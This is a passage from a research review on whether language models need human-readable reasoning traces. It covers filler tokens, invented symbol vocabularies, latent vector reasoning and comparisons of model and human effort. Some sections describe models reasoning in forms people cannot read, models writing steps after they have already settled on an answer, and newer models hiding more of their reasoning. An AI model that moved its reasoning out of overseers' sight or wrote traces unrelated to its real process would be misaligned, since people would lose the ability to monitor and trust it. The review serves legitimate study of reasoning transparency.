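On CoTemp QA, both students were somewhat more likely to give the right answer after a correct trace. The chi-square values, about 4.5 and 4.2, narrowly pass the researchers' own threshold. On MARCO, the relationship is strong but reversed, with right answers less likely after a correct trace. The type of question may explain this, since a request for a description, for example, might be easy to classify but hard to answer in exactly the expected words. On bAbI, about 95% of answers were right whether or not the trace was correct.

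These counts also cast doubt on the study's best-known figure. The abstract says that correct traces led to correct solutions "only for 28% test-set problems", which the project page restates as correct traces leading to correct answers 28% of the time. But for Qwen3-1.7B on CoTemp QA, 57% of correct traces led to a correct answer. Both the trace and the answer were correct in 261 of 950 cases, or 27%, so the published figure is probably a share of all problems rather than of correct traces.

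The results support a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion, that a user can't infer from a correct trace that the answer is right. Many correct traces came before wrong answers, and many right answers followed incorrect traces. On CoTemp QA, a correct trace raised the chance of a right answer by only about seven points.

### Separate explanations for users

Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and they used simple questions that require no special knowledge. They suggest repeating the work with larger models and having experts rate traces in mathematics or programming. In the comparison of correct and incorrect traces, they also used only training sets whose traces were all correct or all wrong, and they tried only one way of dividing a question into steps.

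They mainly recommend separating the two purposes of a trace. Developers should choose training traces for their effect on accuracy, and produce explanations for users by other means. The same group has pursued the first half of this idea by training models on wrong or irrelevant traces for maze problems, and it objects to describing traces as thinking. The recommendation is reasonable even if clarity does no harm in training, because the two goals can conflict, as they did with R1's traces. But the results don't show that developers must give up clarity for accuracy. Nobody has yet made R1's traces easier to follow without removing any of the work or changing its order, then trained student models on both versions.

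The group's later study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, shows that the second half of the recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds. The researchers gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants were in groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers.

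| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| R1's trace | 56.5% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 60.4% | 46.9% |

R1's traces again received the lowest ratings, this time for how well they helped participants understand how the answer was reached. But participants judged answers at least as well with R1's traces as with any other explanation. They liked the one-sided argument best, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it afterwards. Participants shown this argument also accepted more wrong answers than any other group. With about 200 judgements per group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

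The ratings were most misleading for individual traces. When participants found one of R1's traces helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were right, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones made the reasoning clear could therefore pick ones that make wrong answers harder to notice.

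## Can models learn from wrong, meaningless or wordless steps?

People found DeepSeek-R1's traces tedious, but they could still read them. Researchers have also trained models on steps from a different problem, rows of dots, invented symbols and internal vectors that never become text. If any of these models reasons well, version (d) of the claim, that readable traces are necessary, is false. That wouldn't show that models learn such steps as easily as readable ones, and the comparison is only fair if models can learn the unreadable steps without first training on readable ones.

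### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started with random weights and a vocabulary of 944 task-specific tokens, so nothing they learned came from human text.

The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the remaining distance, h, then explores the cell with the lowest total. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 1), cell (2, 1) has g = 1 and h = 2, a total of 3, while cell (1, 2) has g = 1 and h = 4, a total of 5. A\* therefore explores (2, 1) first. Anyone who knows the format can check each entry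 in the search record, such as "create 2 1 c1 c2", which adds cell (2, 1) to the list with g = 1 and h = 2.

Some models learned from mazes with their A\* search records and correct paths, and one learned from the paths alone. Other models learned from shuffled records, so that each maze had its own correct path but the search record of a different maze. A swapped record is as orderly as a correct one but unrelated to the problem. Every model trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows how many of 1,000 new mazes of each kind they solved. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first methods produce mazes without loops, while the other two allow loops.

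| Training mazes | Records | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

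With the same number of examples, swapped records worked about as well as correct ones for the Wilson models and much better for some of the others. The gap on random-wall mazes also appeared when the researchers retrained the models from different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%).

A program checked the traces the models wrote and rejected any with an impossible entry, such as an attempt to explore a wall. For models trained on correct records, between 81% and 98% of correct solutions came with a valid trace, depending on the mazes. Models trained on swapped records also learned to solve mazes, but none of their correct solutions came with a valid trace.

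It isn't obvious how an irrelevant record can help. A model that ignored it should do about as well as the one trained on paths alone, which solved only 10% of Wilson mazes. The model may have learned which cells are neighbours from the records, since these contain far more coordinates than the paths. Writing a long trace also gives the model more computation before it outputs a path. Training on equally long rows of dots would help separate these explanations.

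Consistency seems to matter as well. In smaller runs with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, and rose again as the share of swapped records approached 100%. A model trained on both swapped and unswapped records may not learn when to rely on its trace.

Reinforcement learning then improved the solutions but not the traces. For the model trained on correct records of random-wall mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

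The results differ for a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the records written in English sentences. On depth-first mazes it solved 99.3% after training on correct records, 76.6% after training on swapped ones and 78.2% after training on paths alone. On drunkard's-walk mazes the figures were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%. The researchers consider these preliminary results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped records still raised Qwen's accuracy far above its level before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone did that too, and correct records beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on mazes and mainly needed to learn the answer format. Even so, relevant and irrelevant steps may work equally well only for small models trained from scratch.

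### Altered content and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, instead damaged ordinary written traces. They changed 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
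|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% |
| Unchanged | 66.3% |
| Other traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| All phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

(The published average for the untrained model is 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

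The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", fits most of the table but not the row with all digits replaced. When 70% of the digits are random, the rest still follow from the problem, and a student model that already knows arithmetic can treat the errors as noise. When every digit is random, the student presumably learns that the numbers are unrelated to the question. A pretrained model can therefore learn from badly corrupted content, but not from content with no correct numbers.

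Shuffling the steps leaves each one readable but makes the argument impossible to follow, and it removed most of the benefit of training. A person and a model may both struggle with such a trace because steps now come before the results they depend on. The shuffling result supports the claim more than anything in the maze experiments, where the swapped records kept their internal order. The result of training on only the final solution supports it much less. That solution included a step-by-step explanation and was probably the easiest part to read, yet the student did worse after training on it than with no training.

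All these versions used about the same number of traces, so the results are relevant to version (c). Models did slightly worse when trained on wrong content than on correct content, and much worse when trained on disordered steps. The averages are fairly noisy because one of the four tests has only 30 problems but counts as much as a test with 500.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) deleted every token except numbers and symbols from reasoning traces, with little effect on accuracy. It then replaced some of the numbers with latent tokens, each of which stored a whole number in its internal vector. These worked even better than the written trace for multiplying five-digit numbers, but less well on problems with larger intermediate numbers. For calculations like these, storing the intermediate results evidently matters more than the words around them. Levy and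 colleagues make the same distinction in theory, separating "reasoning tokens", which carry a computation forward, from "reasoning text", which is what a reader understands by the same tokens.

### Dots in place of steps

A row of dots contains no results, but it can still help the model because the model computes internal vectors at every dot, and later positions can use them. Researchers call such meaningless text "filler tokens."

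*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested filler dots on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 15, 75 and 20 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. With lists of 12 strings, a transformer with 34 million parameters reached 66% accuracy when it answered immediately, close to guessing. With dots before the answer it reached 100%, although the model without dots had made five times as many passes over its training data.

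The dots worked only after a particular kind of training, in which half the examples contained dots and the other half contained written steps listing the sum of every pair of strings. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model could learn to compute the sums in parallel, one at each dot, and then look for a third string that completed one of them. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. When they used written steps that depended on earlier steps, as human reasoning usually does, the models failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs, and the model in the ninth hardly used them.

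So a model could learn to reason over dots, which counts against version (d), but it learned this less easily than written steps. It first had to learn from written steps of an unusual kind.

Dots also have a limit that more training can't remove. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so unlike a written "6", it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a very large number of dots, a transformer can solve only highly parallel problems, whereas written steps can let it solve problems outside that class.

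### Filler tokens in larger models

In 2023, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Later models benefit from it, apparently without any training to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler in the form of counting numbers after the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran similar tests on open models, using problems that included chains of simple equations with made-up variable names.

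| Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Arithmetic | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Adding two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | Equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Equations | 31% | 46% |

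The filler's content makes little difference. Opus 4.5 did about equally well with counting, dots and Latin placeholder text. But order can matter, since DeepSeek-V3 gained less from numbers or letters when they were scrambled. Filler placed before the question didn't help on Brauer and colleagues' tasks, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to process the question. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question usually helped at least as much as filler. Repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score to 68.3%, so that model's drop with counting numbers doesn't mean it can't use extra tokens.

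Kimi K2.5 can also produce the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

These models needed only a few examples in the prompt, so the special training that Pfau and colleagues required isn't always necessary. But filler helped much less than readable steps. With up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, about 45 percentage points more than when it answered immediately. Filler raised its score by only about 6 points. Greenblatt also can't rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic in the problems.

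Models may also need less filler or written reasoning as they improve. In late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without showing it.

### What happens at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the missing steps inside DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 using the logit lens, which translates an internal vector into the tokens it makes most likely. Some questions asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). On these, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

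To test whether the model relies on these vectors, the researchers replaced the ones stored at the dots with those from a different question. In one experiment, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The dots contain the intermediate results a person would write down, but the model doesn't seem to compute them as it does when writing out a solution. In a written solution to the equations, each value appeared inside the model just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared layer by layer, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread across more positions. This fits the idea that dots add room for parallel work. The evidence is a visual comparison on a single task, though, and the researchers deliberately chose problems whose intermediate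 results have names. The experiment can't show whether a model would use equally recognisable steps on a problem with no obvious ones.

### Training a vocabulary of invented symbols

A series of different symbols, unlike a row of dots, can carry information from one step to the next. *Thinking Without Words* gives the model 64 new symbols and lets it write a sequence of up to 128 symbols, such as "C AE F A BB D", before an answer.

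Researchers at IBM used written traces to teach the model a use for these initially meaningless symbols. In the first phase, the model saw a question, a written trace, a row of symbols and the answer. The researchers blocked the direct connection between the trace and the answer, so information from the trace could reach the answer only through the vectors at the symbols. In the second phase, they removed the trace. The model generated symbols from the question alone and trained on them together with the correct answer. After three rounds of both phases, they used reinforcement learning to reward symbols that led to good answers.

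The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the answer.

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 | 44.9% | 767 |
| Written traces, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 51.5% | 1,382 |
| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 | 41.9% | 142 |
| Symbols, warm-up with written traces only | 88.0% | 173 | 44.4% | 168 |
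| Symbols, warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 | 50.5% | 174 |

After the full training, the model solved only nine fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500 than the model that reasoned in words, and it used less than a tenth of the tokens. Shuffling the symbols lowered its accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order mattered and the model wasn't using them merely as filler. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason in steps that people can't read.

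The result on the 2025 AIME is less convincing. The model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning, but it generated an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these could have been symbols, so nearly all the output was ordinary text, and much of the reasoning may have taken place in the answer.

The symbols were also harder to learn than written steps. Without the warm-up, the model did slightly worse than before training on both MATH-500 and GPQA. A simpler method, inserting copies of a single "pause" token, scored even lower, at 78.6% on MATH-500. The successful version was first trained on traces in ordinary language, so its success isn't evidence that a model would learn the symbols equally well from scratch.

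Training on written traces may not be the only way to prepare a model. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which pause tokens improved results on several benchmarks when developers added them in pretraining, but gave mixed results when they added them only in fine-tuning. Pretraining with pause tokens requires no written solutions to particular problems, but the model still learns from a large amount of human text.

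### Feeding vectors back into the model

Latent reasoning removes tokens from the intermediate steps. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues' method, for a fixed number of steps the model's final internal vector becomes its next input, and then a marker switches the model back to writing tokens. CODI, a later method, does the same but first passes each vector through a small extra network. Because the vector returns to the lowest layer, each step can build on the last, which isn't possible with dots.

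Both methods use written traces in training. Coconut starts with a model that reasons in words and replaces the written steps with vectors, one at a time, until none are left. CODI trains a version that reasons in writing alongside the latent one and pushes their internal vectors at a key token closer together.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained both kinds of model with six latent steps and compared them with models that answered immediately or reasoned in words. One of their tests, ProsQA, gives the model a network of "is a" statements and asks which category something belongs to.

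| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 Small | ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

The advantage of latent reasoning on ProsQA in the table probably comes from the training, which included written solutions that the immediate-answer models never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent steps short or skipped them, the models almost always gave the same answers. The researchers then trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that each way had the same training behind it. Immediate answers came within 0.4 percentage points of latent reasoning on ProsQA and a similar logic test. Hao and colleagues had suggested that Coconut explores several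 paths through the network at once, but a model that gives the same answer without its latent steps doesn't need them for such a search.

On arithmetic, the latent models in the table did need at least some of their steps. But in the models that could answer in all three ways, latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than answering immediately, and 3.5 to 29.3 points lower than written steps. These models can learn to reason without words, but they gain less from it than from written steps, even with written traces to guide them. Larger or better-trained models might do better, since these are tiny by current standards and the Llama version of Coconut fell well short of a published score.

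### Readable steps inside latent reasoning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode the latent steps in arithmetic, the task that required them. They translated each vector into its ten most strongly favoured tokens and searched these for the steps of a known correct solution. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Among the favoured tokens, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order.

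The search found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and for 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions to other problems with the same number of steps only 2% to 8% of the time, even though it had five chances to find one. The high figures depend on letting the search take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, it found complete solutions for only 8% to 17% of correct answers in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly contained the results of the steps and not their inputs.

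The researchers also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. It proposes a calculation that could have produced a decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes as it should. If the proposed step is 10 × 3 = 30 and the question is changed from 3 crosswords to 4, the decoded number should change to 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this produced a full set of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. It worked much less often on incorrect answers. The test covered only 460 problems with suitable numbers, and the researchers don't claim that the models' answers depend on the decoded steps.

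Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions to these kinds of problem, so their vectors may follow human-like steps because of that training. The decoded steps therefore don't establish that models generally reason in human-like steps when nothing forces them to use words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that their methods may fail on models with a weaker natural-language prior, such as ones that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

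## What human and machine reasoning share, and where the analogy fails

A model whose internal vectors decode to 30, 40 and 70 reaches the same intermediate results as a person working on paper, but two reasoners can be alike in other ways too. People who attribute readable traces to a structure shared by human and machine reasoning rarely specify which structure they mean.

Suppose a person and a model both look for the largest two-digit number divisible by 6 and by 8. Each writes, "It must be a multiple of 24. 24, 48, 72, 96. So it's 96." The records are identical, but they could reflect up to five kinds of similarity, and each needs its own evidence.

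| What could be shared | In the example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both write "multiple" and "so" | The same words occur in the same senses in many human and model records |
| Kinds of step | Both combine the two conditions, list candidates and choose one | The same categories of step fit both sets of records |
| Order of steps | Both find 24 before listing its multiples | The same kinds of step follow one another on the same problems |
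| Effort | Both take longer to find the largest three-digit number | People's solution times rise and fall with trace lengths over many problems |
| Underlying process | In both, finding 24 is what leads to the list | Changing or removing a step has the same effect on both, or internal measurements match |

Someone who knows that 4 × 24 is 96 might see the answer at once and write out the steps afterwards to justify it, while a model might be unable to find the answer without writing them. Both would then write the same words and steps in the same order, even though they reached the answer by different processes.

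Shared vocabulary is the least informative of the five. Because training on human text gives models a natural-language prior, they would write "so" and "wait" even if nothing else about their reasoning resembled ours.

### Solution times and trace lengths

The best evidence of similarity is that people and reasoning models spend the least and most effort on the same types of problem. In a study published in PNAS in 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave both the same seven types, including syllogisms, relational reasoning and judgements about everyday causes. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people and counted the tokens in the models' traces, since a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. Arithmetic took the least effort for both. The ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies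 it to a new one, took the most.

Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated with human solution time at an average of 0.57 within tasks and at 0.97 across tasks. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven averages, and many rough measures of difficulty would separate simple sums from grid puzzles. The 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in solution times within a typical task.

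People and models might both spend longer on a problem just because it has more text to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) statistically controlled for text length. Its 120 participants chose between two explanations of what happened in the middle of a very short story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

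Arthur chose this task because the form of the question doesn't show how hard it is. With a syllogism, a model could have learned that certain forms usually come with long solutions. After the correction for text length, the correlation between trace length and solution time ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B among the reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and 0.33 for R1, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging trace lengths over 25 runs with some randomness raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single trace is a noisy measure of how hard a model finds a problem.

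People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. Participants were right 82.5% of the time on stories that R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Arthur argues that models that had memorised the answers would not make such human-like errors. The shared failures could also arise because the official answers to some stories are doubtful, which would lower everyone's scores on those stories.

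### What a match in effort can establish

Hu and Wang summarise three critical letters that followed the PNAS study. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for "2 + 2", which suggested to them that models have simply learned to be wordy. Hu argued that a trace may help produce later text without representing the computation. Dujmović compared inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour to drawing conclusions about cars from birds. For example, both take longer on longer journeys, but that doesn't mean they move by the same mechanism.

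De Varda and colleagues replied that the match they described was in what problems require, not in the procedure for solving them. On that reading, the finding fits the earlier argument about small steps, because any person or machine that adds digit by digit has to do more work when a sum involves a carry.

To test whether longer traces reflect only wordiness, Hu and Wang compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as having a carry or not, or three numbers instead of two. The harder version produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. A carry reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in digits but not in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast. A uniform habit of writing too much wouldn't produce this pattern. However, adding three numbers also takes more writing than adding two, so part of the pattern would appear in any system that spells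 out its steps.

Hu and Wang also found the same average match with human times at low, medium and high effort settings. That result is weak, because the settings barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, and by their own criterion a stable match means little unless the traces change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

Trace length is an imperfect measure of effort. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes models that keep writing steps after they have settled on an answer. Predicting the answer from the model's internal state and ending the trace at that point cut token use by up to 68%, with little loss of accuracy. A long trace may therefore consist mostly of writing up an answer the model reached early.

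Comparing attempts at the same problem shows a difference between people and models that comparing across problems misses. On ARC-type grid puzzles, people who succeed take longer than people who fail, but models' failed attempts have longer traces than their successful ones. On a relational task, successful attempts were longer for both. People and models may both work more on harder puzzles, but more of the models' extra work seems to go into attempts that are already failing.

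### Copying traces without copying the effort

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained to reproduce R1's traces did not acquire its match with human effort, which suggests that the match does not come with readable steps. (The first idiom in the title refers to someone who copies the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.) The study compared six models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on six of de Varda's tasks.

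| Models | Average correlation with human solution times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The distilled models answered more questions correctly than their instruction-tuned counterparts, even though their trace lengths matched human effort less well. Human-like effort is evidently not necessary for improvement on these tasks. The distilled models also wrote in R1's style and at roughly R1's overall length, but produced long traces for the wrong problems, which shows that a model can pick up the vocabulary of reasoning without matching human effort.

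Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like allocation of effort comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation destroys it. Fine-tuning does treat every token of a trace alike, so it doesn't specifically train the student to recognize when a long search is worthwhile. But the instruction-tuned models had a correlation of 0.53 without R1's kind of training, which leaves a fairly small role for reinforcement learning. The experiment also included no students trained with outcome rewards after distillation, so it can't show whether that training would restore the match.

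### Practice

People's need for explicit steps changes as they learn. A learner driver may talk through every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear while chatting. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) looked for the same progression in models. They used reinforcement learning to train several models on programming, primary-school mathematics and common-sense questions, and tracked accuracy and trace length.

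Traces began to lengthen before accuracy improved, kept lengthening as it rose, and shrank once it levelled off. After training, the models did about as well with their reasoning switched off. Singh and colleagues compare this with the "four stages of competence", a popular account of learning in which a person is first unaware of being bad at something, then becomes aware of it, then succeeds with conscious effort, and finally succeeds without thinking about it. They liken the trace to working memory and the model's weights to long-term memory.

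The comparison with humans is an analogy, since the study has no human participants. The evidence for the curve is weak. The paper describes 100 rounds of training with measurements every 50, which would give only about three points per run, and its main chart pools models and tasks. The share of traces counted as correct fell as accuracy rose, but a trace had to include every step to count, so if a model skipped steps it no longer needed, its traces would have been counted as incorrect.

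As their traces shrank, the models quickly got worse at tasks they weren't training on. This differs from human practice, since someone who becomes fluent at mental arithmetic doesn't normally lose the ability to answer common-sense questions. Shorter traces might therefore indicate both that a model has mastered a skill and that it is specialising too narrowly.

Even if the pattern holds, it suggests that readable steps are not needed permanently. Explicit steps would help in learning a skill but would be unnecessary afterwards, as in the theoretical work on parity.

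### Kinds of step and their order

Comparing the steps themselves requires categories that apply to both people and models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* takes 28 such categories from cognitive science. Some are properties of sound reasoning, such as coherence. Others concern the control of one's own thinking (setting goals, or judging whether one knows enough), the organisation of knowledge (by cause, time or rank, for example), and operations like checking a result or backtracking. GPT-4.1 scored each category as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2) in 192,212 traces from 18 models.

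For a direct comparison, people thought aloud while solving some of 30 problems that required no special knowledge, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models each solved all 30. The table shows average scores for some of the elements, adjusted for length because longer records have room for more elements.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Going through steps in sequence | 1.09 | 1.82 |
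| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Breaking a problem into parts | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| Abstraction | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Checking a result | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Every kind of reasoning step in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces, but in different proportions. The models used more of nearly every kind, while people more often commented on their situation and on what they did or didn't know.

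The reasoning behind wrong answers also differed between people and models. In people's transcripts, the coherence score fell from 1.81 for right answers to 1.02 for wrong ones, whereas the models' wrong traces remained highly coherent. Coherence would therefore be a better guide to mistakes in people's reasoning than in models'. The checking score fell more in the models' traces, from 0.79 for right answers to 0.21 for wrong ones, than in people's transcripts, where it fell from 0.55 to 0.32. An absence of checks may therefore be a more useful warning sign in a model's trace.

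To study order, the researchers recorded which kinds of step tended to follow which. Models most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved. In successful records from both people and models, identifying the relevant features and constraints came first, and people usually started that way when diagnosing a fault or analysing a case. People and models are less alike in the order of their steps than in the kinds of step they use, at least on problems without a standard method.

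Strong models did better when prompted to order their reasoning steps as successful traces do. On a dilemma, for example, the prompt told the model to identify the competing positions, then think of possible resolutions, then work out what each would lead to. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models lost accuracy. This suggests that strong models can use a better order than their default. It doesn't show that the better order is distinctively human, because successful traces from models had it too. The dilemma scores are also debatable, since dilemmas have no agreed answer. GPT-4.1 judged the responses against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of the gain could come from responses becoming more like Claude's.

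These figures come from the latest version of the study, and some of its conclusions have changed. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* reports only 54 human transcripts and gains of up to 26.7%, and says that people use more abstraction and conceptual processing than models. In the latest version, with 1,346 transcripts on matched problems, models score higher on both. That reversal with better data is a reason to treat the remaining contrasts as provisional. Another is that one model labelled all the records, and it may recognise an element more easily in fluent text than in an automatic transcript of someone talking.

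### Which earlier sentence matters?

A trace could have the same vocabulary and steps as human reasoning, in the same order, and still come from a different process. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a later one depends on.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 primary-school word problems, which gave 30 traces. They deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. They always took the model's most probable token, so any change came from the deletion and not from random sampling. Another model rated the new sentence's similarity to the original from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having mattered if the rating was 2 or less and as not having mattered if it was 8 or more, and they left out the cases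 in between.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had affected the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without that earlier sentence.

Participants averaged 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Technical background, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time (42% in the abstract). Participants scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance.

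One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four candidate sentences, the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to discuss what it should find first. A reader would naturally choose the candidate that repeats the figures from the problem, but deleting that one made no difference.

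The example also shows a limit of the test. The problem still contained "60 m", so deleting a sentence that repeated it removed no information. The remark about breaking things down affected what the model wrote next, but presumably not its answer for how far James ran. Participants may have understood the logic of the solution but failed to predict how a deletion would change the model's next sentence. There is no comparable score for text written by people, because a person can't continue as if they had never written a given sentence. The results are therefore good evidence that readers misjudge which sentences affect what the model writes next, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which ones affect the answer.

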